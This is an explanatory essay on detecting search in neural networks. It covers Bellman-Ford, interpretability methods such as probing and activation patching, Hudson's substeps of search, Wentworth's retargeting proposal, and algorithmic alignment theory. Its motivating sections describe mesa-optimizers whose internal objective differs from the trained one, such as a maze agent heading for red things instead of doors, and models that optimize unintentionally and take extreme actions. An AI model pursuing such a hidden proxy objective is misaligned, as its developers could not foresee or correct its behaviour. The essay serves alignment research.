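# Detecting search in neural networks by finding the simple steps they repeat

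## Search, greedy choice and dynamic programming

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs score well on examples. Often nobody knows how the trained network works. It may use many rules of thumb to turn inputs into outputs. It may also run a search, which is a process that represents several candidates, evaluates them and chooses based on the evaluation. A candidate can be an action, a plan, part of a plan or an outcome. Many search methods mostly repeat one simple operation, so some researchers have proposed looking for such repeated steps inside networks as a sign of search.

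*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes familiar search programs as generating candidate solutions, scoring them and using the scores to narrow down the candidates. It adds that the candidates need not be whole solutions. A chess player may search through threats rather than moves, and anyone who checked only for a list of moves would miss that search.

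### A graph with two routes

Suppose one-way toll roads join four places. The tolls are 1 from S to A, 4 from S to B, 10 from A to T and 2 from B to T. The task is to find the cheapest route from S to T. Computer scientists call this a graph, the places nodes and the roads edges. There are only two routes from S to T, so a search could simply add up the tolls on each, which come to 11 through A and 6 through B.

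A greedy algorithm takes the option that looks best now and never revises it. At S, a greedy traveller takes the road to A because it has the lowest weight. The only way on from A adds 10, which brings the total to 11. In the lecture notes *Dynamic Programming*, the computer scientist Jeff Erickson warns students that greedy algorithms solve very few optimisation problems correctly, though they are most people's first idea.

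Dynamic programming solves a problem by solving its smaller subproblems once each and reusing the stored answers. Here the subproblems are the cheapest costs of reaching each node from S. Write d(X) for the cheapest cost of reaching X. Any route to T must arrive from A or from B, and the part before that last edge had better be a cheapest route too, since otherwise one could swap in a better one. So

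d(T) = min{d(A) + 10, d(B) + 2}.

*From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms* (van Melkebeek, 2025) calls equations of this kind the Bellman equations. In general, d(t) is the smallest value of d(v) + length(v, t) over all edges from a node v to t.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm turns the equation into a procedure. Every node stores the lowest cost found for it so far, which at the start is 0 for S and infinity for the rest. The repeated step works on one edge. It takes the number stored where the edge begins, adds the cost of the edge, and writes the sum at the far end if it is smaller than the number already there. A pass applies this step to every edge. If each pass uses only the numbers left by the pass before, the graph develops like this:

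| | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| After pass 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In the first pass A and B get their costs, while T stays at infinity because its neighbours' costs were still infinite when the pass began. In the second pass T has two possible costs, 1 + 10 = 11 through A and 4 + 2 = 6 through B, and the smaller one is kept. The third pass leaves every cost unchanged. This state is called a fixed point, and the procedure can stop there. Each node also records which neighbour its cost came from, so that the route can be recovered. Here T records B, and B records S.

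Bellman-Ford counts as a search under the definition above because the 11 and the 6 at T represent two candidates, and the algorithm chooses between them by cost. It never lists whole routes. The correct values appear in a recognisable order, spreading outward from S one edge at a time. After k passes, every node whose cheapest route has at most k edges holds its final value.

Some greedy algorithms do better than the one that found a path of length 11. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for route-finding when no edge has a negative length, repeatedly picks the unsettled node with the smallest stored distance and settles it permanently. On this graph it settles A at 1, then B at 4, then T at 6, which are the correct shortest distances. Van Melkebeek derives it from the same equations as Bellman-Ford, using the fact that extending a path can never make it shorter. Erickson's textbook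 chapter *Shortest Paths* presents the common shortest-path algorithms as variants of a single one, which applies the add-and-compare step wherever it would lower a number, until no such place remains. The variants differ in the order in which they take the edges. So a person who found the add-and-compare step inside a network would have learned a good deal, but would not yet know whether the network was running a greedy algorithm or a dynamic program.

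### Why the repeated step is cheap to run

There is little to save with two routes, but there is more to save in a graph with five layers of three nodes between a source and a target, where every node has an edge to every node in the next layer. Each path passes through one of three nodes in each layer, so there are 3⁵ = 243 paths from source to target, but only 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 3 = 42 edges. Computing each path's total separately and comparing the totals takes 1,215 additions (five per path) and 242 comparisons. Working through the layers in order takes 42 add-and-compare operations, because each edge in a graph without cycles needs handling only once.

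The algorithm saves work by discarding partial routes early. There are 27 ways to reach any given node in the fourth layer, and once the algorithm has found the best of them, it can ignore the other 26, whatever the rest of the route is. The number of paths also grows much faster than the number of edges. Ten layers give 59,049 paths and 87 edges, while twenty give about 3.5 billion paths and 177 edges.

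The 42 operations must happen in the right order. If the order isn't known in advance, a machine can update all the edges at once and repeat, as Bellman-Ford does, but the right cost then takes six rounds to reach the target. More parallel hardware can't reduce the number of rounds in this procedure, because each round uses the results of the previous one.

"Cheap" here means needing few operations to run. The word can also mean that a network needs few training examples to learn an operation, which is the subject of a separate theory called algorithmic alignment.

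### Optimizers, and why anyone would want to know

Much of the interest in whether networks search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, and the person who designed it did the optimizing.

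Abram Demski's reply, *Selection vs Control*, argues that this definition covers only one of the two processes people call optimization. Selection tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one, and only that final output counts. Control has a single path through the world and must steer as it goes, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. A chess program does both, because it examines many possible moves before choosing each one and has one actual game to play well. On Demski's account, a controller that does no search could still steer strongly towards a bad outcome, so showing that a network doesn't search wouldn't show that it is safe.

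One reason to look for search is that a network's behaviour in training may not reveal its objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things behave identically throughout training. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second agent will competently navigate to the wrong place. Examining the objective inside the network might distinguish the two agents even when their behaviour doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about models that optimize when nobody intended it and take extreme actions as a result. They assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

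### What happens inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these lists, one layer after another. Each run from input to output, called a forward pass, predicts the next token. To write a sentence, the software appends the predicted token to the text and runs the model again.

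The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. The attention heads work in parallel and copy information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. In a language model, they can copy only from the same or earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately.

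These components could plausibly implement Bellman-Ford. The streams for A and B would hold their costs, an attention head would copy these to T, and a perceptron would add the edge costs and keep the smaller sum. Training might not produce this arrangement, but the sketch shows where a repeated step could occur. A repeated step is one operation that a network applies several times, at different layers, passes or positions, each time using the results of earlier applications.

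An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, which makes repeated steps harder to learn. *Searching for Search* points out that if a search algorithm needs the same subroutine at several depths, the model must learn it separately at each one. The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps a single forward pass can perform. Both facts give reason to doubt that transformers search much within one pass, although a model that writes out many tokens can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next.

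A network with shared weights uses the same parameters at every repetition, so training has to produce the step only once, and the network can run it more times on a larger problem. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* stresses this advantage in the case of Bellman-Ford. Repetition in such a network is not evidence of search, because the designer built it in. If the same operation appeared at six layers with separate weights, training would have had to produce it six times, which would need an explanation.

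### Probes, patching and ablation

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier, or a simple formula, that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations. For example, researchers might run a network on thousands of graphs, record the activations at T after each layer, and train a probe to recover the lowest cost found so far. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations.

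The main limitation of probing is that a successful probe shows only a correlation. Researchers have trained probes to read "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, but *Searching for Search* notes that such a probe could be picking up the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. Similarly, a probe for the cheapest route might be reading the average edge cost. Even when the quantity is present, later layers may never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes about probes in general.

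*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the most basic way to fit a line, recovered their target quantity well but failed when the researchers used the probes' directions to alter the activations. This happened on a toy transformer even when the probe was trained on every possible input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with the features the model's output was sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

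Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Overwriting one activation with its counterpart from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the model's answer to "Paris".

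The same experiment works on the small graph. Suppose a network is asked for the first stop on the cheapest route and correctly answers B. If the cost of B to T rises from 2 to 9, the right answer becomes A, because the route through B now costs 13. A researcher saves the activation that seems to hold the cost of B to T in the first run and pastes it into the second. If the answer switches from A to B, that activation was enough to restore the original answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the reverse experiment, which pastes from the altered run into the original one, instead tests whether the network needs the activation to keep its answer. The two experiments can give different results when an answer depends on two components jointly, because corrupting either one is enough to change the answer, but both must be restored to bring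 it back.

Ablation is a blunter method that sets a component's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, to see what stops working. Since one activation may carry several kinds of information, ablation can do damage unrelated to the quantity under study. It can also understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an ablation disables the head that normally does a job. In one study, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

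Even with interventions, researchers need a good guess about what to look for. They may want to know whether a network proposes candidates at all, but linear probes test whether it represents candidates in a form the probes can read. *Searching for Search* concludes that a negative result from such probes is weak evidence against the hypothesis that the network proposes candidates.

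## The proposal to look for the steps of a search

Looking for search in a network requires some idea of what it would look like there. NicholasKees and janus describe their essay *Searching for Search* as a loose collection of thoughts and confusions on that question. They expect learned search, meaning search algorithms found through training, to look quite different from anything a programmer would write. They also admit that they can't define search well enough to say whether a given network is doing it.

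Rubi Hudson drafted a response in the same year and published it in 2024. Hudson wanted a definition precise enough to guide someone looking inside a network, and began by comparing three methods. "Babble and prune" generates random options, scores them and uses the best to guide the next round. Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a single option. Binary search, which is roughly how people look up a word in a paper dictionary, starts with every option and discards half of those remaining at each step. The options may be actions, final outcomes to work back from, or points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze.

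Under a definition broad enough to cover all of these, a search starts with some options, repeatedly uses them to produce new ones, and stops when it has chosen an action. Hudson calls this definition useless for finding search in a network because it gives no guidance on what to look for. It is so broad that even a thermostat can be described as searching over "up" and "down". Looking for one specific algorithm is more practical, but it fails if the network's method is unlike anything people would have thought of.

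### Ten substeps

Hudson suggests looking for smaller things, either the options under consideration or the substeps that update them. Hudson lists ten substeps in the essay but does not claim that the list is complete. The examples below are all about someone planning a trip to a meeting in another city.

| Substep | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | New options appear | Writing down three possible trains |
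| Eliminating | Some options drop out | Crossing off the train that arrives too late |
| Evaluating | Options receive scores | Noting the price of each train |
| Comparing | Options receive a ranking without scores | Preferring the train to the coach, without saying by how much |
| Modifying | An option's properties change | Moving the departure an hour earlier |
| Merging | A smaller set replaces a larger one and keeps only properties found in it | Combining the outward half of one itinerary with the return half of another |
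| Splitting | A larger set replaces a smaller one | Dividing "travel on Friday" into morning and evening |
| Thinking | The options stay the same, but the view of the problem changes | Rereading the invitation and realising that punctuality matters more than price |
| Rearranging | The options stay the same, but their order or grouping changes | Sorting the trains by arrival time |
| Selecting | Later steps deal with only some of the options, or with one final choice | Looking further into the two cheapest trains, then buying a ticket for one |

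Several of these substeps can describe the same event. Hudson points out that merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. The add-and-compare step of Bellman-Ford also spans several rows of the table, because it generates a new cost for a node, compares it with the stored one and eliminates the larger. So two researchers could understand exactly what a network computes on one input and still disagree about which substeps they had found and what the network would do on unfamiliar inputs.

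By the time of publication, Hudson had come to see substeps only as a way to make a hard problem somewhat easier, and thought the whole attempt to find search might be too conceptually muddled to be worth pursuing. Many processes that fit the broad definition have no consistent objective, so finding such a process might not reveal what the network is searching for. Still, knowing which options a network considers would rule out some kinds of search. Tracking the substeps through training might also give researchers some warning that a model was about to start searching.

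### The argument and its weak points

The case for looking for repeated steps depends on five premises, though neither essay sets them out in this form:

1. A forward pass is too short for an open-ended search, so a network that searches must approximate one with a series of simple operations.
2. Training favours cheap operations.
3. The network uses the same operations repeatedly.
4. Researchers can find these operations.
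5. Finding them shows that the network searches.

**A series of simple operations.** In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov imagines a typical forward pass as having at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. These limits rule out long chains of steps but allow a great deal of work in parallel. The layered graph has 243 paths from source to target, and no path's total depends on any other's, so a wide enough network could compute all 243 totals at once and then pick the smallest. That network would be searching, but without repeating an add-and-compare step layer by layer through the graph. A language model that writes out ten options, rates them and picks the best is also searching, but it does so across many forward passes, in steps that anyone can read.

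One reason to expect training to produce search is that a search can be a compact substitute for a complicated set of behaviours. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. Specifying every turn takes a lot of information, but a general method for finding paths has a short description. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a solver for all mazes even though it used only one maze.

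They also offer a small model of why varied tasks should favour search. Let P be the amount of optimization that training can supply, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possibilities. The model will face N situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Suppose the trained network does x bits of optimization itself whenever it runs, and that training must spend f(x) bits to give it this ability. Whatever is left goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly, but the N situations have to share it. Each situation therefore gets

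(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x, then with 10 situations the best choice is no search, which gives each situation 100 bits of tuning. With 100 situations, tuning alone provides only 10 bits each, while putting everything into search provides 20. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and the result depends heavily on how much of P it takes to build a searcher, which nobody knows.

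Vendrov objects that an algorithm with a short description can still take a lot of computation to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. A network's amount of computation is fixed before training, and training optimises how the network uses it. Any computation used to compare candidates could have gone into better rules of thumb, so Vendrov expects such rules to outperform search in most cases, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Hubinger and colleagues make the compatible prediction that penalising long descriptions favours mesa-optimizers, while penalising long running times works against them.

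In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Vendrov was equating search with brute force. Good search methods reuse earlier results and concentrate on subproblems, and Wentworth thinks people do this too. Vendrov replied that a person who directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much that resembles search. Much of this dispute is about what the word "search" means. It also matters less for single steps than for whole searches, because adding two numbers and keeping the smaller sum is simple to describe and quick to run. But so are many rules of thumb, so a preference for simple, quick operations doesn't by itself favour the steps of a search.

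The premise that a search repeats simple steps fits ordinary transformers badly. A maze-solving program is short because it contains a loop, and the programmer writes the loop's body only once. An ordinary transformer has no loop, so a step that takes 10,000 weights takes 60,000 if six layers use it. *Searching for Search* concludes that algorithms that reuse a subroutine many times effectively have long descriptions in a transformer, which removes much of the advantage that the maze example gave search.

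Training also has to be able to find the algorithm. Gradient descent makes small changes that mostly improve performance, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that an optimization algorithm might bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. Repeated steps could be easier to learn. If one add-and-compare step already helps with short routes and a second helps with slightly longer ones, training could acquire them one at a time.

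Some evidence suggests that transformers refine their answers gradually. The logit lens is a technique for reading what a language model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. According to *Searching for Search*, it appears to show that models find candidate answers in early layers and update them in later ones. Each layer might change the answer in a different way, though, in which case no single operation repeats. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, but that network is recurrent, so its designers built in the repetition.

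It is hard to recognise an operation without recognising what it operates on, and the candidates in a search may not be solutions. The chess player who searches through threats is one example. Suppose a traveller could choose among 1,024 itineraries. Getting down to one takes ten halvings, or ten bits of optimization. If the traveller realises that any acceptable itinerary must arrive before noon on Tuesday, and only 32 do, this realisation provides five of the ten bits before the traveller has looked at a single itinerary. *Searching for Search* calls this searching over constraints, which are conditions that every solution has to meet. It can be very efficient, partly because the same constraints apply to many goals. Almost any long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

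Candidates may also be compressed. Chess masters remember positions well because they treat familiar groups of pieces as single units, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network might similarly store a plan as a reference to its own concepts, and the more it compresses the plan, the harder the result is to distinguish from noise. Hudson adds that a search may deal with groups of actions at one stage and outcomes at another, so there may be no common format to look for.

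These difficulties partly support Hudson's approach, since pieces of an algorithm should be easier to find than the whole. Research so far is consistent with this. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* notes that studies of chess networks and language models have found particular mechanisms for looking ahead but have not fully explained the algorithms involved.

Hudson thinks that finding a substep such as evaluating or modifying would be strong evidence of search. This seems too optimistic. An image classifier scores every label and selects the highest, which amounts to two of the ten substeps, yet NicholasKees and janus use image classifiers as an example of computation that narrows down possibilities without being the kind of optimization they worry about. A reader of Hudson's essay made a similar suggestion about language models, which score every possible next token before one is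 chosen. Hudson answered that a model's output is the whole set of probabilities, and that producing one such set requires no search. By the same reasoning, one scoring operation in a network is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the network scores alternative plans and acts on the one with the best score.

### Five marks to look for

The objections suggest what better evidence would include. The following five marks are a working yardstick and not an established test.

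1. The same function recurs at several layers, passes or positions.
2. Each use takes in the results of earlier uses.
3. The network represents alternatives, meaning at least two candidates for the same choice.
4. A score chooses among them.
5. Changing the score or the goal changes the action accordingly.

Bellman-Ford has all five on the toll-road graph. It repeats the add-and-compare step and uses the cost it found for B to find the cost for T. It compares two candidate costs for T, 11 and 6, and keeps the smaller. If the toll from B to T rises from 2 to 9, the best first stop changes from B to A.

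A network could show the first two marks and still not search, for example by cleaning up a noisy image a little more at each layer. The network that adds up all 243 paths at once has the other three marks but not the repetition. So a researcher who finds no repeated step has ruled out one way of searching and should be careful about concluding more.

The marks don't separate greedy algorithms from dynamic programming either. The greedy traveller also compares alternatives by a score and repeats the comparison at every stop. A well-chosen change can separate them. The higher toll from B to T makes Bellman-Ford switch its first stop, but the greedy traveller still goes to A because he looks only at the tolls out of S.

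*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) contains a more specific checklist for planning inside agents that learn from rewards. Probes must be able to recover consequences several steps ahead, substantially better than a suitable baseline. The agent must also refine its plan over successive rounds of computation, revise a route that is blocked or inferior, and be able to extend several partial plans in parallel. These requirements overlap with the marks above. Another item is whether plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. This would identify one particular search algorithm, so a network could fail this item and still be searching in another way.

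### Retargeting

The fifth mark also matters in practice, because if a network keeps its goal separate from the machinery that searches for ways to reach it, people might be able to replace the goal and keep the machinery. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the name "retargeting the search". The proposal assumes that an advanced AI will develop a general-purpose search process, which can take in many different goals, and an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the goal of the search.

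Wentworth's main argument for the idea is that developers could set a model's objective directly. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is the problem of making a model's own objective match the one its developers trained it on. Developers would still have to choose a good objective, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly statement of research priorities, still has retargeting as its last step and identifies a better understanding of how minds form abstractions as the main bottleneck. One commenter doubted that a model would contain the right concept, since ideas like love and humour may come naturally only to minds built like human ones.

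Bellman-Ford illustrates the easiest case of retargeting. Its passes compute the lowest cost from S to every node, so a traveller going to A instead of T only has to read a different entry. A network that had just memorised "go to B first" for this map would have nothing similar to edit. *Searching for Search* gives a reason why a learned search might be retargetable even if training gave it only one goal. A process that breaks problems into subproblems has to aim at a different target for each, so it benefits from machinery that accepts any target.

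The difficulty is that efficient searches usually depend on shortcuts, which may work for only one goal. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised ways of telling whether a move is likely to win. These would not help someone who wanted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. That person would probably also have to recompute its endgame tables, which store the results of positions with few pieces.

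Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind raised a related objection, which *Highlights: Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on "Retargeting the Search"* (2023) reproduces. A model that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten plans and takes the best, most of its competence lies in how it came up with those ten, and changing the goal used to compare them might not change much. Wentworth answered that some shortcuts depend on the environment more than on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide for any start and finish. Wentworth also clarified that only the outermost goal would need replacing, because the search should still be able to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected real ones to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor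 role.

*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) explains that changing a search's goal would pose several problems even in a system with the right structure. Someone would have to find the part that sets the goal, decide what the new goal should be, and know how the agent would encode it.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports a small-scale attempt. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes predicted its likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the raw game observations, because the situation usually made the next goal obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' directions didn't make it pursue other goals. The researcher then trained copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights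 into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copies.

The write-up suggests that the transplanted weights strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as going for coal when coal is nearby. It reports no sign of long-range planning that could be pointed at a new goal. So although the edit looks like successful retargeting, changing what an agent pursues is not enough for the fifth mark to support search. There should also be evidence that the agent compares alternatives and that the edit changed which one scores best.

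## Learning theory: when a network has only the step to learn

The case for looking for repeated steps assumes that training favours operations that take little compute. Bellman-Ford's add-and-compare step is one such operation, and training would be even more likely to produce it if it also took few examples to learn. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a theory of when few examples are enough, called algorithmic alignment (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). Roughly, a network should learn an algorithm easily if the network's layout already supplies the algorithm's loops, leaving only the step inside them to learn.

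Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why some kinds of network do much better than others on reasoning tasks. They prove that a large enough multilayer perceptron, the plain network that also sits inside each transformer layer, can compute anything that the more structured networks in their study can. So the difference must lie in what the networks learn from a limited number of examples, not in what they can represent.

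### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for every node of a graph and updates these lists in rounds. In each round, a small perceptron takes in a node's own numbers, a neighbour's numbers and the cost of the edge between them, and produces a message. The node adds up the messages from all its neighbours, and the total becomes its new list. If h stands for the lists and w for the edge costs, the update of node u in round k is

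hₖ(u) = Σᵥ MLPₖ(hₖ₋₁(u), hₖ₋₁(v), w(v, u)),

where the sum runs over the neighbours v. A final perceptron can combine the lists of all the nodes into one answer. In the same notation, Bellman-Ford's update is

dₖ(u) = minᵥ {dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)}.

Both procedures run in rounds, and in each round they loop over the nodes and their neighbours. A graph neural network has these loops before training. To run Bellman-Ford, its perceptrons only have to learn how to treat a single edge, for example by adding the toll of 2 to B's cost of 4 and passing on 6. A plain perceptron that receives the whole graph as one long list has to learn the loops as well.

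In this formula, the same perceptron handles every pair of nodes within a round, but each round has its own perceptron. Repetition across node pairs is therefore built in, but any repetition across rounds would have to come from training.

### The definition and what follows from it

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a function is to learn by its sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples needed for the learned function to come within a chosen error ε of the right answer on a new input with probability at least 1 − δ.

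Now suppose that a network has n modules, such as the perceptrons of a graph neural network, and that it should learn a function g. Assign a function to each module. These module functions generate g if the network would compute g whenever every module computed its assigned function. The network aligns with g, with value M, if

n × (the largest sample complexity among the module functions) ≤ M.

A small M means good alignment. Suppose a network has four modules, three of which need 1,000 examples and one 5,000. Then M is 4 × 5,000 = 20,000. If a single module had to learn the entire algorithm and needed a million examples, M would be a million. Several assignments may generate the same g. Finding the best one is generally hard, but any assignment with a reasonable M gives a usable bound.

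To show why a loop is expensive for a single module, Xu and colleagues extend an earlier result about very wide two-layer perceptrons. It covers functions that are sums of terms of the form α(β·x)ᵖ, where x is the input, α is a number, β is a list of weights and p is either 1 or an even number. For a function with one output, the number of examples required is at most proportional to

(Σ p|α|‖β‖ᵖ + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

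where ‖β‖ is the length of β. Every term adds to the cost. A single update has few terms, whereas a loop written out as one function has terms for every node and every pass. Nothing in a plain perceptron's layout lets it reuse what it has learned about one node for the others.

Their worked example adds up the squared differences between all pairs in a set of ℓ numbers. One squared difference, (x − y)², has α = 1, β = (1, −1) and p = 2, so it contributes 4 to the sum in the formula. A graph neural network with one round has to learn only this function, because its layout does the adding up. A plain perceptron has to learn a term for every pair. With 25 numbers there are 600 ordered pairs of different numbers, so the 4 becomes 2,400. In general, the plain perceptron's bound is larger by a factor that grows like ℓ². Jegelka (2022) points out in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* that this is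 a gap between two upper bounds. It doesn't prove that the plain perceptron needs that many more examples.

Even if every module has an easy function to learn, the whole network might be hard to train, because each module's errors feed into the next. Xu and colleagues prove that good alignment is enough under three assumptions:

- **Sequential training with intermediate labels.** The modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the imperfect modules before it, but its labels show the correct result of its own step.
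- **Stability.** Slightly different training inputs lead to a only slightly different learned function.
- **Lipschitz continuity.** A change in a learned module's input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

Under these assumptions, M examples are enough for the network to learn g, with an error and a failure probability proportional to ε and δ. The proof bounds the error one module at a time. If the fixed multiples are both 1 and we ignore the summing over neighbours, an input error of e becomes an output error of at most 2e + ε. The bound is ε after the first module, 3ε after the second, 7ε after the third and 127ε after the seventh. The theorem treats such factors as constants, and Jegelka notes that they depend on the number of modules, the size of the graph and the Lipschitz constants.

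The intermediate labels are the most important assumption for detecting search. They give the correct cost of every node after every pass, so they specify in advance what the network's intermediate numbers should be. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, in which the network receives only the final answer. Xu and colleagues trained their own networks in the ordinary way and still found the pattern they expected, but they found it in the test accuracy, which doesn't reveal the intermediate numbers.

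### Four tasks

The experiments compared plain perceptrons and graph neural networks with a third design called Deep Sets. Deep Sets applies one perceptron to each object separately, adds up the results and passes the total to a second perceptron, so it has a loop over objects but none over pairs. The researchers tuned all the models until they fitted their training examples perfectly, so a model with low test accuracy had learned something that worked on those examples but failed on new ones.

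In the easiest task, each example was a set of 25 treasures with locations, values and colours, and the models had to output the difference between the highest and lowest values. The plain perceptron was right on 9% of test examples and Deep Sets on 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the plain perceptron was right on every test example, since it only had to subtract the lowest value from the highest.

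The next task was to name the colours of the two treasures that were furthest apart. Deep Sets scored 21%, while graph neural networks scored above 90%. Deep Sets are at a disadvantage because a distance isn't a sum of separate contributions from two objects. If the distance between x and y were always f(x) + f(y), all distances would be zero, because each object is at distance zero from itself, which makes f(x) zero for every x.

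Xu and colleagues tested dynamic programming with a shortest-path problem disguised as a game. A trainer starts at level zero and has to defeat one particular monster out of ten. The trainer can fight only monsters above their own level, and takes on a monster's level and location by defeating it. Each fight adds the distance travelled times the difference in levels to a total that the trainer must minimise. Fighting a level-4 monster six squares away adds 24, but stopping halfway to fight a level-2 monster reduces the total to 12. The models had to learn this rule from 200,000 games as well as find the lowest total. Graph neural networks with four rounds reached 94% accuracy and those with seven reached 95%, while those with fewer than four did not generalise well. Extra data also helped the better-aligned models more. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the four-round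 network's accuracy by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets.

The last task was subset sum, in which a network must decide whether any subset of six whole numbers between −200 and 200 adds up to zero. Graph neural networks failed, but a network that Xu and colleagues designed for the task scored 98%. It passes every subset through the same small network and keeps the largest result, which makes it a brute-force search over up to 64 candidates. Like a network that adds up all 243 paths at once, it has no repeated step, because it checks the candidates side by side. Good alignment can favour this kind of search as much as a step-by-step one.

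Xu and colleagues predicted that graph neural networks would fail on subset sum, arguing that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast solution is known, and that dynamic programming can't solve NP-hard problems. The claim about dynamic programming is too strong. A standard dynamic program for subset sum keeps a table of the totals reachable so far, and six numbers of this size have at most 2,401 totals. The networks more likely fail because the table doesn't fit their layout, in which the nodes stand for the six numbers.

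Li and Littman (2021), in *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment (Student Abstract)*, tried the same approach on planning under uncertainty. The standard method, value iteration, resembles Bellman-Ford but allows for actions with uncertain results. It repeatedly updates each state's value from the rewards and values that each action is likely to lead to, keeping the value of the best action. They trained networks to rank squares by value on a slippery grid, where moves don't always succeed. A graph neural network modelled on value iteration still did well on an 8 × 8 grid, where the accuracy of a plain perceptron fell sharply.

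### Four rounds instead of seven

The monster game result casts doubt on recognising an algorithm by counting its repetitions. Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds, because the route with the lowest total weight may have seven steps and each round carries the totals only one step further. Yet the four-round network was almost as accurate as the seven-round one.

Xu and colleagues explain this with a two-ended version of Bellman-Ford. One set of costs spreads forward from the start, while another spreads backward from the goal. The algorithm finally tries every node u as a meeting point and takes

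minᵤ {cost from the start to u + cost from u to the goal}.

Searching from both ends covers routes of up to 2k steps after k rounds, so four rounds are enough for an eight-step route. On the toll-road graph, one round from each end is enough. The forward costs are 1 for A and 4 for B, and the backward costs are 10 for A and 2 for B. The total is 11 through A and 6 through B, so the cheapest route costs 6.

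The accuracy figures fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Suppose every node stored its costs to all the other nodes. The first round would record the direct costs, and each later round could join two stored routes into one. The stored routes could then have up to two steps after two rounds, four after three and eight after four. This algorithm would also fail on seven-step routes with three rounds and succeed with four. Its modules would have to handle a whole row of costs at once, which may make it harder to learn, but the number of rounds doesn't rule it out.

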